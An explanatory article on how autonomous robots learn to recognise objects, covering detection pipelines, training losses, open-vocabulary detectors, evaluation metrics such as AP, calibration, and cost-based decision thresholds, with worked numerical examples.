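# Learned object recognition in autonomous robots and how reliably it tells objects apart

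## What a robot must do to recognise an object

Object recognition in robotics means assigning a category, and usually a position, to something in sensor data. A kitchen robot assigns the category "cup" to part of a camera image, a delivery robot assigns "pedestrian", and a fruit-picking machine assigns "ripe apple". Autonomous robots act on these categories without a person checking them first, so a wrong category can directly cause a wrong movement. Nearly all current systems learn their categories from examples. Engineers collect large numbers of images, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit them.

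A robot clearing a table might find a cup, a kitchen knife and a pill bottle. It must put the cup in the dishwasher, and pick up the knife by the handle and put it in a block. It must return the pill bottle to its shelf and never throw it away. Each object requires a different movement, and the robot must work out, in some form, what the object is before it can choose the right one.

### From camera image to movement

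A depth camera records the colour at each pixel and the distance to the surface there. Nothing in this grid of numbers marks where a cup ends and the table begins. *Kitchen Robotic Manipulation utilizing Foundation Models* (Jeon, Yamsani and Kim, 2026) presents a dish-handling robot whose software finds objects in separate stages, which makes the process easy to follow.

A camera on the robot's arm photographs the scene from three positions. An open-vocabulary detector, which searches for whatever a text prompt names instead of using a fixed list of categories, looks for "dishware" in each picture and draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around every candidate. Another network trims each box to a mask, the set of pixels that the object covers. Because the network processes each picture separately, the software then has to work out which masks show the same object. It uses the measured distances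 to project the masks from one view into another, then divides the area that two masks share by the total area they cover. If the result is above 0.6, it treats the two masks as one object.

At this point the robot has a numbered cluster of 3D points, identified only as "dishware". To name the object, the software compares the cluster with stored 3D models of the dishes in the kitchen. It selects at most three that look most similar, fits each to the measured points and keeps the one that overlaps best. This gives both the category and the pose (the object's position and orientation). Engineers have already stored suitable grips for each model. The software rules out any grip that the arm cannot reach, that would catch a neighbouring object or that would cause a collision, and plans a path for one of the rest. Mapping and segmenting the scene took 1.9 seconds on average, naming and fitting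 took 0.19 seconds per object, and planning the motion took about 2 seconds.

The robot chooses a stored grip by the object's name, so if the software takes a cup for a bowl, the robot uses a bowl's grip on the cup. The problem is worse for the pill bottle because Jeon and colleagues assume a known inventory of dishes. The bottle would be an unknown object, one that belongs to none of the categories their system can report. The robot would leave it alone if every stored model fell below the similarity threshold, but would put it in the dishwasher if a small cup scored well enough.

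The system succeeded in 259 of 296 trials on real robots. (The paper reports success above 87% on every task, but its count for cup stacking is 111 out of 132, or 84%.) Most failures happened because a soft gripper slipped, and only a few came from faulty detection. Success rates like this one measure the whole act of picking something up, but a robot can get a secure grip on the wrong object. For that reason, *CLARO* (Kim, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), which tests a system that digs a named object out of clutter, scores recognition and grasping separately in simulation. One score is the share of episodes in which the system marked the object it had been told to find, and the other is the share of attempted grasps that held. The paper's main figure for a real arm, 88.8% over 80 trials with 40 objects, is again for the whole task.

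Some newer robots have no such stages to inspect. They use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The network still has to treat the knife differently from the cup, but it need not ever produce the word "knife".

### Kinds of recognition task

Engineers use "recognition" for several tasks with different outputs. Classification gives one label to a whole image, which suits a photograph of a single cup but helps little with a laid table. Detection gives a label and a box for each object. Segmentation works pixel by pixel, and Maham and Tashfa (2025) distinguish two forms in *Deep Learning Perspective of Scene Understanding in Autonomous Robots*. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a category, so two touching cups become a single "cup" region. Instance segmentation gives each cup its own region, which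 a gripper needs in order to pick up just one.

A robot can make errors when it divides a scene into separate objects. *Learning Object-Centric Spatial Reasoning for Sequential Manipulation in Cluttered Environments* (2026), which describes another robot that retrieves objects from a pile, notes that the software may find more or fewer objects than are present. It may count two nested cups as one object, or a knife with a napkin across its middle as two. The robot removes one object at a time and looks again, because each removal usually exposes more of what remains.

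Identification means picking out one particular object among others of its kind. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, studied robots that must fetch "my cup" from among similar cups. Vision-language-action models tend to treat the phrase as "a cup". Their method uses about five photographs of the owner's cup. A detector finds all the cups in view, the software matches each photograph to the cup it most resembles, and the system selects the cup with the most matches. It then tints that cup in the camera image and rewrites the instruction to, say, "the red cup". Without these cues, the robot chose among lookalikes more or less at random. On the example table, the pill bottle poses the same problem, because two people in one household may own identical bottles, and the correct label "pill bottle" would not show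 whose shelf it belongs on.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the robot encounters 1,000 objects, of which 50 are knives. If it is looking for knives, the base rate, meaning the share of objects in the category sought, is 5%. A confusion table compares the robot's answers with the correct ones (the numbers are invented).

| | Really a knife | Really something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reports "knife" | 45 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) | 60 |
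| Robot reports something else | 5 (false negatives) | 935 (true negatives) | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a robot reports 60 knives in a test with 50 real ones, and 45 of its reports are right. The 15 reports of a knife where there is none are false positives, and the 5 knives that the robot missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of reports that are right, which is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Recall is the share of real knives that the robot found, which is 45 out of 50, or 90%.

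The two ways of confusing a pair of objects are rarely equally harmful. A robot that mistakes a knife for a spatula may hand it to someone blade first, while one that mistakes a spatula for a knife wastes a little time on a careful grip.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not show this. The robot in the table gets 980 of 1,000 answers right, or 98%, but a robot that never reported a knife would still score 95%. Precision has a weakness too, since it falls when knives become rarer even if the detector stays the same. Engineers also quote precision and recall for detectors because neither measure uses true negatives. A detector searches a whole image, which contains any number of patches without a knife, so true negatives have no natural count.

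### Why robots learn their categories

On a factory line, engineers can often do without learning. *Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments* (Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara, 2007) describes lines where the robot handles a few known objects, mechanical feeders present them in a fixed position, engineers control the lighting, and people usually stay out while the machine moves. Under these conditions, a hand-written rule can be enough. If only cups and saucers come down the belt, always upright and under the same lamp, the robot can recognise a cup by the rule "taller than five centimetres".

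The rule fails once engineers no longer control the scene. Kemp and colleagues point out that objects in a home turn up in cabinets, in sinks and upside down. Some are one of a kind, others have changed through wear, the light varies, and objects block one another from view. An unstructured environment is one that nobody has arranged for the robot, such as a kitchen, a street or a field. Even a perfect camera would not solve the problem, because different objects can look alike. *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?* gives the examples of a lemon and a tennis ball, which may be indistinguishable from some angles, and of a remote control and a phone lying face down.

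A programmer can refine the rule by using regularities, as the same paper recommends, such as the fact that most cups have handles. But tumblers have no handles and measuring jugs do, and every exception needs more code. In 2019 the Toyota Research Institute imagined a robot that throws away a mug after dinner, one a child had painted for her father, because it did not recognise it as a mug. A robot that learns uses examples instead of a list of exceptions. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) expected robots to need learning in such variable places, but warned that the makers of a robot that learns may be unable to predict exactly what it will do where people use it.

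The division between the two kinds of place persists. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, the large majority of industrial robots now at work still follow scripts or a human operator. In homes, the most complete dishwasher-loading demonstration Epoch AI found, by the robotics company Figure, covers glasses, bowls and plates but no forks or knives. Recognition may not be the obstacle, because thin cutlery is also hard to grip.

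### Three senses of discrimination

Writers on robots use "discrimination" for three different abilities, and a system that has one of them may lack the others.

Labelling images is the most limited form of object recognition. A program sorts pictures of knives and cups, for example, into categories. Someone has already chosen the pictures and the categories, and the task ends when every picture has a label.

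Telling physical objects apart takes more than labelling images correctly. Suppose a magazine with a knife on its cover lies on the example table. A program that labels this part of the image "knife" is right about the picture, but a robot that reaches for the knife will grip paper. Depth readings would reveal the mistake, because the cover is flat. Unlike a program that sorts pictures, a robot can also move its camera, push things aside or touch them. But it has to do these things well, and a high score on a collection of photographs is no evidence that it will.

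Judging what an object is for, or what status it has, is a separate task from identifying it. Suppose someone cuts bread with a kitchen knife at breakfast, and in the evening someone holds the same knife, intending to stab a visitor. A good detector correctly labels it "knife" both times, but the knife is a weapon only in the evening.

The law of England and Wales shows what that further judgement involves. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Offensive Weapons, Knives, Bladed and Pointed Articles*, an article is legally an offensive weapon if someone made it for causing injury, adapted it for causing injury, or has it with them intending to injure. A camera can help with articles made to injure, such as a butterfly knife, because they have distinctive shapes. It helps less with adapted articles. The standard example is a bottle that someone broke on purpose, which may look the same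 as one that fell off a shelf. Whether the kitchen knife is an offensive weapon depends on the intention of the person holding it, which does not change the knife itself. Carrying a blade in a public place is a separate offence, with a defence for people who need it at work, so a cook on the way to a restaurant may carry a knife that another passer-by would be prosecuted for carrying.

A network could also learn visible signs of intention, such as a raised arm or a person backing away, and the result might be useful. These signs often accompany a threat, but an actor on a stage produces them too. The network would need its own tests, because the error rate of a knife detector does not measure how often the network mistakes a cook for an attacker. Judging the legal status of people and objects in war raises the same difficulty, with far more serious consequences. The difficulty also arises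 on the example table, where "pill bottle" is the right label for both a full bottle, which is medicine, and an empty one, which is rubbish.

### What makes discrimination reliable

Reliable discrimination means telling objects of different kinds apart with a known and acceptably low error rate under the conditions of use. Somebody must have measured the rate, and a first week without mistakes does not count as a measurement. How low the rate must be depends on the consequences of an error. Missing 5 knives in 50 may be tolerable if the robot slides everything onto a tray, but not if it passes cutlery to children. The conditions of use are those of the kitchen where the robot works, including evening light and dirty dishes.

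Test accuracy is the share of right answers on a fixed collection of examples. It supports a claim of reliability only as far as those examples resemble what the robot will meet. Marino and Tamburrini stress that a robot that does well on a test may still do poorly on cases nobody has tried.

Robustness is how little performance drops when conditions change. Kim and colleagues tested it by rendering their simulated scenes both in flat light and in light with shadows and colour casts. A robot that correctly names 70% of objects under every lamp in a house is robust, but it isn't reliable enough to sort medicines. The factory rule about cups taller than five centimetres is reliable only until someone changes the belt, so it isn't robust.

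Commercial warehouse robots come closest to this second pattern, since they handle a wide range of goods in surroundings designed for them. Epoch AI puts their reliability above 99%, possibly at 99.9%. That estimate is based on interviews with roboticists and covers picking and placing goods, so it does not give an error rate for recognition.

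## How robots learn to classify objects

To train a network to tell cups, bowls and cans apart, engineers collect pictures, and a person labels each one with the object it shows. Training on these labelled examples is called supervised training. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training changes the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, a little at a time.

### From scores to a weight update

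A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers. The first layers compute simple features, such as edges and patches of texture, and later layers combine these into larger ones, such as a rim or a handle. The network learns these features during training. Engineers used to design them by hand, which Maham and Tashfa blame for the poor performance of older systems in changing surroundings.

The last layer computes one score for each category. For example, a picture might produce scores of 4 for cup, 2 for bowl and 1 for can. These scores have no fixed scale, so the softmax function converts them into shares that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all three. For the cup, that is 54.6 divided by 64.7, or about 0.84.

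| Category | Score | e to the power of the score | Share | Loss if this is the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 4 | 54.6 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Bowl | 2 | 7.4 | 0.11 | 2.17 |
| Can | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 3.17 |

The last column is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the output is from the label. It is the negative natural logarithm of the right category's share. The same scores give a loss of about 0.17 if the object is a cup and 2.17 if it is a bowl. The loss approaches zero as the right category's share approaches 1 and grows without limit as that share approaches 0, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

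The training program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. With softmax and cross-entropy, it first finds the slope of the loss for each score, which is the category's share, minus 1 if that category is the true one. For a cup, the slopes are −0.156 for cup, 0.114 for bowl and 0.042 for can, so the loss falls if the cup score rises and the other two drop.

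Suppose one feature, the curve of the rim, has the value 2 in this picture and is multiplied by a weight of 1.5 in the cup score. The slope for that weight is −0.156 × 2, or −0.312. The program subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, from the weight, which raises it from 1.5 to about 1.53. The calculation continues back through the earlier layers, so the weights that produce the features change too. The program then repeats this with the next pictures, and it usually goes through the whole collection many times.

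Engineers also decide which differences between pictures a robot should ignore. They add altered copies of a picture, such as its mirror image, to the training data under the same label. In *RF-DETR*, which presents a fast detector, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) flip pictures from left to right but never upside down. They reason that a self-driving car trained on upside-down people might mistake a reflection in a puddle for a pedestrian.

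### An object of a fourth kind

The three shares must sum to 1 whatever is in the picture, so a network shown a pill bottle still divides the total among cup, bowl and can.

Softmax uses only the differences between scores, which makes this worse. Scores of −4, −6 and −7 give exactly the same shares as 4, 2 and 1. A pill bottle that resembles none of the three could therefore come out as a cup with 0.84, although all its scores are very low. (Even for real cups, a share of 0.84 need not mean that 84% of such answers are right, which is a matter of calibration.)

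One remedy is to score each category separately. Robinson and colleagues use the sigmoid function for their detector's class scores, which converts a score of 4 into 0.98 and a score of −4 into 0.02 regardless of the other categories. The pill bottle could then fall below a threshold in all three. But training does not guarantee low scores for objects that were not among the examples, and the bottle could still score high as a can because it is a white cylinder and resembles one.

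Another remedy is to add a fourth category, "other", with its own examples. This helps with objects that resemble those examples, but the examples cannot include everything that is not a cup, a bowl or a can.

### Adding a box

Older detectors either picked out regions likely to contain an object and then classified them, or did both in a single pass, which was faster but less accurate. Many single-pass detectors also needed another step to delete duplicate boxes.

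Most of the detectors in this section follow a newer design with a fixed number of slots, called object queries. Each query uses information from the whole image to produce class scores and four numbers that define a box. In Meta's detector SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), each layer corrects the box from the layer before.

During training, the program pairs each labelled object with one query, choosing the pairs that fit best overall, and trains the leftover queries to report nothing. An unlabelled object therefore counts as background, so if many training pictures contain unlabelled pill bottles, the detector learns to ignore pill bottles. The loss now has several parts. *OPUS* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds up terms for the category, the box coordinates, the overlap with the true box, and an exercise in which the network repairs boxes that the program has deliberately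 disturbed.

Engineers compare a predicted box with the true one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, the same overlap measure that Jeon and colleagues' robot uses for masks. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels to one side, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. The predicted box could be up to 33 pixels to one side and still pass a test that requires an overlap of 0.5. The limit falls to 14 pixels at 0.75 and to less than 3 at 0.95.

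Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall at a chosen overlap. In a simplified example, a detector returns four boxes for test pictures containing three knives. The software sorts the boxes by confidence score, and the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is 1 when the first knife is found, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so AP is the mean of these, 0.92. If a stricter overlap disqualifies the second box, the next knife is found only at the fourth box, where precision is 2/4. The remaining knife is never found and counts as 0. AP drops to 0.5, although the detector has named all three knives correctly. Researchers average AP over all categories and usually multiply the result by 100.

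### Words in place of a fixed list

Users can change the categories of an open-vocabulary detector by editing a text prompt, without retraining the detector. One part of the network turns the prompt into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and another part turns each region of the image into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts the network so that the vectors for a picture of a cup and the word "cup" point in nearly the same direction.

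The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. With only two numbers per vector, a region's vector might be (0.6, 0.8), and the prompts' vectors might be (0.8, 0.6) for "cup", (1, 0) for "bowl" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "can". Because these vectors all have length 1, multiplying the region's numbers by the matching numbers for each prompt and adding the results gives similarities of 0.96 for cup, 0.60 for bowl and 0.28 for can.

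Softmax and cross-entropy can also train this space. Wei and colleagues use them to train a detector that a user prompts with an example object instead of a word. For each object, the matching example is the right answer and all others in the batch are wrong. They divide the similarities by a fixed number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.1 would turn the three similarities above into scores of 9.6, 6 and 2.8, and give the cup a share of 0.97.

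Gladkova, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OV3D-Bench*, built a very simple open-vocabulary detector from existing parts. They took the boxes from a detector trained on a fixed list of categories, cropped the image inside each box, and compared it with every category name in the test. The software labeled each box with the most similar name, or discarded the box if no name reached a similarity threshold. This lets a system whose detector was trained only on cars, pedestrians and cyclists label a tram. On Argoverse 2, a set of driving scenes not used in its training, the system scored 11.1 AP for 3D boxes, while the best of three purpose-built open-vocabulary detectors scored 4.8.

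SAM 3 mixes the prompt into the image features early, and each query then gives a score for whether it matches the prompt. A separate presence score estimates whether the thing in the prompt is in the picture, and the software multiplies the two scores. If someone searches a table for a pill bottle that is not there, a white mug might match at 0.7, but a presence score of 0.1 lowers the result to 0.07. Carion and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding training phrases for things that are absent from an image but easily confused with what is in it. With 30 of these phrases per image, a measure of how well the detector judges presence, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.44 to 0.68. The presence score added 0.05 in a separate comparison.

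These detectors need very many labels, and people no longer write most of them. SAM 3 was trained on 4 million different phrases. Software proposed the masks, and people focused on the cases where the software failed. OPUS was trained on about 8 million images, 55% of which were annotated with help from SAM 3. Wei and colleagues filter these labels, but a detector trained on another detector's labels can still learn its systematic errors.

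Open-vocabulary detectors often find an object but give it the wrong name. Gladkova and colleagues show an ordinary vehicle that five detectors located and gave labels such as "truck", "truck cab" and "railed vehicle". They conclude that detectors place boxes much better than they name them. This holds for the objects detectors find, but they also miss many. Even when any label was accepted and the overlap threshold was a lenient 0.15, the best detector found only 33% of the objects in Argoverse 2.

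The wording of the prompt also matters. *Pro-Bench* (Nwankwo, Alaran and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open-vocabulary configurations on more than 13,000 images from robots' cameras, wording each request in three ways. SAM 3 scored 41.7 AP, at an overlap of 0.5, with the original descriptions, but only 4.4 when "a photo of" was added in front of them. It found only 2.4% of the objects under all three wordings. SAM 3's developers designed it for short noun phrases, so the test goes beyond its intended use, but the owner of a kitchen robot would not know that. Not every detector has this weakness, as the larger version of OWLv2 scored about 57 with and without the extra words. Ten of the 16 configurations did best with a bare category name.

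### From pixels straight to movement

In a vision-language-action model, the training label is a movement. A person steers a robot arm through a task many times while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and what the arm did. Each recorded moment becomes a training example. For instance, an image and the instruction "put the knife in the block" might be paired with moving the gripper two centimetres forward and turning it slightly. The model typically outputs a short list of numbers for how far the gripper shifts, rotates and opens. Some designs divide each number's range into intervals and train with cross-entropy, treating the intervals as categories, while others predict the numbers directly.

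Training usually starts with a network that has already learned from pictures and text, so it contains a good deal of information about knives and cups. But the loss measures only the difference between the network's movement and the person's. If the demonstrations show the same grip for cups and bowls, the loss doesn't penalize the network for failing to tell them apart. And if the knife was always to the right of the plate, the network may have learned to reach to the right of the plate rather than for the knife, which would produce the wrong movement when the table was laid differently.

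The network does not output a label showing what the robot took an object for. Engineers can check indirectly by training a small classifier on the network's internal numbers and testing whether it can tell knives from cups. If it can, the network holds information that distinguishes them, but the robot's movement may not depend on that information. Some developers make the network output a short plan, such as "pick up the knife", before the robot moves. The plan can be useful, but the arm may not follow it. Lee and colleagues' method for fetching "my cup" puts a separate detector in front of the network to choose the cup, and an engineer can inspect that choice.

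### Naming, rejecting and checking

| | Detector with a fixed list | Open-vocabulary detector | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can name | Only the categories it trained on | Whatever a short phrase describes, with uneven accuracy | Nothing as a separate output, though it can respond to names in an instruction |
| What it can reject | Objects that score low in every category, if it scores categories separately or has an "other" category | Regions that match no prompt well enough | Nothing by default, unless its examples include refusals or another program stops it |
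| What engineers can check | Boxes, labels and scores, with an error rate for each category | The same, but only for the prompts they tested | Movements and task success, and internal features indirectly |

Engineers can fill in a complete confusion table for a fixed list because they know all the possible answers, but they cannot do this for an open vocabulary. Testing "knife" does not measure the error rate for "something sharp", and SAM 3's results show that adding a few words can change the results substantially.

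An open vocabulary solves only part of the unknown-object problem, because the person who writes the prompts must still name the objects to look for. A robot searching for "cup", "bowl" and "can" will not label a pill bottle as a pill bottle. A language model can propose the names instead, but accuracy drops. *VL-SAM-v3* (2026) reports 53.4 AP on part of LVIS, a test collection with a very long list of categories, when the test supplies the names, and a best score of 44.8 when a language model has to propose them.

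The vision-language-action model is the hardest to check, though it may handle cutlery better than a robot that chooses stored grips by name. A household would learn about its mistakes by finding knives in the wrong place, and an engineer could not easily tell a recognition error from a clumsy movement. A developer could run a detector alongside the model and stop the arm when their outputs conflict.

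### Learning after deployment

Training can continue once the robot is in use. Its owner can correct its mistakes, or its maker can collect pictures from many homes and send out new weights. Continued training is useful because a robot that cannot learn will keep failing to recognise the same objects, such as a mug painted by a child.

Any such change alters the system that the engineers tested, and it can affect other categories because categories share features. If the owner says that the object in the earlier picture, which scored 4, 2 and 1, is a bowl, the slope is 0.844 for the cup score and −0.886 for the bowl score. With a rim feature of 2 and the same step size as before, the cup's weight for that feature falls by about 0.17 and the bowl's rises by about 0.18. For a real cup that had the same scores and rim feature before the update, the changes to this feature's weights alone lower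 the share for "cup" from 0.84 to 0.75. Over many updates, a network can lose much of its accuracy on old categories while it learns new ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

A small amount of new training data can greatly improve a detector's accuracy. Carion and colleagues raised SAM 3's score on RF100-VL, a test made up of 100 specialised image collections, from 15.2 to 36.5 AP with ten examples per category. This helps anyone adapting a robot to a new kitchen, but a score measured before such an update is nearly useless as a description of the detector after it.

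The source of new labels also matters, because a robot that learns from its own guesses may train on its own mistakes. Carion and colleagues tested something close to this by leaving food and drink out of SAM 3's training and then adding them back with labels of different quality. Unchecked labels from the software helped somewhat. Labels that a second AI system had checked helped far more, and eventually worked as well as labels that people had also checked.

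A robot's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. If someone adds the prompt "measuring jug" to an open-vocabulary detector, some objects that used to match "cup" may now match the new prompt better. Adding a 3D model to those stored by a robot like Jeon and colleagues' has a similar effect. A test result therefore applies only to a particular set of weights, prompts and stored models. Makers can keep it valid by freezing all of these between releases and repeating the tests before each release. If every robot learns separately in its own home, a maker with a thousand robots soon has a thousand different systems, none of them tested in its current state.

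### The best detection scores in 2026

The standard test for detectors is COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories. LVIS uses the same images but has 1,203 categories, according to *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026). Researchers usually report results on COCO's 5,000 validation images. According to *GRAIN* (2026), the standard AP score averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and allows at most 100 boxes per image. It also averages over the categories, so the toaster category counts as much as the person category.

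*DINOv3* (2025) reports the highest comparable COCO score among the papers considered here, 65.6, or 66.1 with extra processing of each test image. Its detector keeps the 7 billion weights of a pretrained network fixed and trains only 100 million new ones. Robots often need a faster detector, and *GTR* (2026) is among the most recent real-time designs. In the table, "zero-shot" means that the detector did not train on that collection.

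| Source | Type of detector | COCO | LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DINOv3* | Fixed list, very large | 65.6 | not given |
| Robinson and colleagues | Fixed list, real-time | 60.1 | not given |
| *GTR* | Fixed list, real-time | 59.4 | not given |
| Carion and colleagues | Text prompt, zero-shot | 56.4 | 53.6 |
| Wei and colleagues | Text prompt, zero-shot | 49.6 | 43.0 (smaller "minival" set) |
| *VL-SAM-v3* | Text prompt, zero-shot | not given | 53.4 (minival), 43.5 (full validation set) |

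Some published figures are higher but measure an easier task. Wei and colleagues report 68.1 on COCO when the detector has to find the remaining objects in a test image after being given the true box around one object of each category, which a robot entering a kitchen would not have.

Robinson and colleagues' detector has an AP of 60.1, which is an average that includes scores at very strict overlap thresholds, not the percentage of labels that are right. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, it scores 78.5, which is the more useful figure if the robot only needs to know roughly where a cup is. Object size makes an even larger difference. The detector scores 76.2 for large objects and 43.2 for small ones, which cover less than 32 by 32 pixels and may well include a knife seen from across the room.

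*DINOv3* describes performance on COCO as mostly saturated, and Robinson and colleagues argue that designers have fitted their detectors to this one collection. Their best evidence comes from YOLOv8, a popular family of fast detectors. The medium version beats the smallest by 12.1 points on COCO but by only 1.5 on RF100-VL, after training on each collection in it. Their example of D-FINE is weaker. They say it does worse than the older RT-DETR on RF100-VL, but their results show this only at an overlap of 0.5, and by only 0.2 points. D-FINE is a point ahead on the usual average.

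The choice of category names in a test can also hide errors. Gladkova and colleagues criticise tests that prompt a detector only with the categories present in each picture, because the detector then cannot mistakenly report a sofa in a street. On ScanNet-200, a collection of indoor scenes with 196 categories, one detector scored 1.9 times as high when prompted this way as when it had to consider every category.

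AP is also a limited measure for robots because it depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. A detector can therefore do well even if no single threshold separates its good boxes from its bad ones. Carion and colleagues made a test that discards predictions with confidence scores of 0.5 or less and penalizes detectors for reporting things that are absent. On the test's most carefully annotated part, SAM 3 scored 55.7 out of 100 for boxes. People scored 74.0 rather than 100 partly because a phrase such as "large cup" has no single right answer.

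## How a classification becomes an action

After a robot labels an object, it must decide whether to act on the label. The right decision depends on how likely the label is to be correct and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

Suppose a robot that clears tables may throw away empty pill bottles. If it bins a bottle that still holds medicine, someone may miss a dose. If it leaves an empty one on the table, someone has to bin it later. Let C_FP be the cost of acting wrongly, C_FN the cost of failing to act, and p the probability that the bottle really is empty. Throwing the bottle away costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and leaving it costs p × C_FN. Throwing it away is therefore the cheaper choice when

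(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If losing the medicine is 99 times as bad as leaving rubbish on the table, the threshold is 99 / (99 + 1), or 0.99.

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive this rule from a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and fact. Correct decisions can have a cost too, since a trip to the bin takes time, so C_FP is the extra cost of acting when the label is wrong, and C_FN is the extra cost of holding back when it is right. Only the ratio of the two affects the threshold, so the owner only has to decide how many empty bottles left on the table would be as bad as one lost dose. When a mistake can kill someone, people will disagree about the ratio and about who may set it.

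Each action has its own probability threshold. Picking the bottle up to look inside does little harm if the label is wrong, so the robot can do it even when the label's probability is much lower than 0.99.

For a car that may have to brake for a pedestrian, failing to act is the worse error. If failing to brake is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the threshold is a 0.01 probability that a pedestrian is there, so the car should brake even when there is probably nobody in front of it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

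*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies the rule to a driving detector. The user chooses how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed object. If the user chooses 10, the software keeps every box with a probability of at least 1/11, or about 0.09. A low threshold cannot recover every missed object. Even when the detector kept almost every candidate box, 11–18% of the objects in the test images had no box.

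### Whether a score is a probability

The rule requires a probability, but a detector outputs a confidence score. The score can be used as a probability only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its labels are correct. In a calibrated detector, predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

Suppose throwing away a bottle that isn't empty counts as a loss of 99, and leaving an empty one counts as a loss of 1. If the robot's "empty" labels with a score of 0.99 are right only 90% of the time, the average loss from throwing these bottles away is 0.1 × 99, or 9.9, and the average loss from leaving them is 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. A robot that treats the score as the probability that the label is right will throw them away, even though the average loss is eleven times as high.

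To measure calibration, engineers sort detections into bins by score. For each bin, they find the gap between the average score and the share of detections that were right. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each bin. For example, a detector might make 600 detections in one bin, with an average score of 0.95 and 90% right, and 400 in another, with an average score of 0.60 and 50% right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), which defined this measure for detectors, warns against comparing results that use different numbers of bins.

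A detector can have a low average calibration error but a large error in the top confidence bin, which is the one that matters for a threshold of 0.99. The average also excludes objects that the detector never reported, so a detector that misses half the pedestrians can still have excellent calibration.

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured this error for two detectors that place 3D boxes around road users and other objects in traffic. One uses cameras and the other lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They then recalibrated both on labelled driving data by fitting a curve for each category that replaces a score with the share of detections with similar scores that had been right. They tested the same curves on data with ten kinds of artificial disturbance.

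| Calibration error | Ordinary data, raw scores | Ordinary data, recalibrated | Disturbed data, raw scores | Disturbed data, same recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector | 15.5% | 1.9% | 22.5% | 7.1% |
| Camera detector | 8.6% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 7.4% |

Recalibration reduced the lidar detector's error by a factor of eight and left its average precision unchanged at 54.5. Much of the benefit disappeared on disturbed data, but the recalibration curves still removed about two-thirds of the lidar detector's error. The paper's description of standard recalibration on such data as close to no calibration at all is therefore too harsh for these curves. Beemelmanns and colleagues also developed a correction that adjusts confidence when an object's internal features look unfamiliar. Adding it to the same curves lowered the errors on disturbed data only slightly, to 6.9% and 7.2%.

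Scores can also be too low. In fog, Taylor and colleagues' software gave some boxes a probability near 9% of containing a real object, but about 17% of those boxes did. A car using that software would discard boxes that it should have kept under the user's setting.

Newer networks may be better in this respect. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image classifiers kept their calibration on altered images much better than older ones did. The study tested only how networks label whole images, which is easier than finding objects in a street.

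Vision-language-action models have no label to calibrate, so *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares the model's confidence with the success of the whole task. A robot that reports 80% confidence should succeed in 80% of those trials. Some of these models assign probabilities to their own movements, but those probabilities predict task success poorly. According to *CalVLA* (2026), a robot can remain confident in its movements after its gripper has missed the object, because imitating demonstrations does not teach a network whether its own attempt will succeed.

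A maker can set a threshold without using probabilities by trying many thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm. Ling and Sheng point out that this only requires the classifier to rank the examples correctly by how likely they are to be the sought object. The chosen threshold still depends on the examples, including how common the sought objects are among them.

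### Why most alarms for rare objects are false

Suppose a robot encounters 10,000 objects, and 10 of them are of the kind it is looking for. Its detector reports 99% of those 10 (its recall) and wrongly reports 1% of the other 9,990 (its false positive rate). On average, that gives 9.9 correct alarms and 99.9 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are correct.

The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

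| Sought objects among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 500 | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |

If only 10 in 10,000 objects are the kind the robot is looking for, its false positive rate has to fall from 1% to about 0.001% for 99% of its alarms to be correct.

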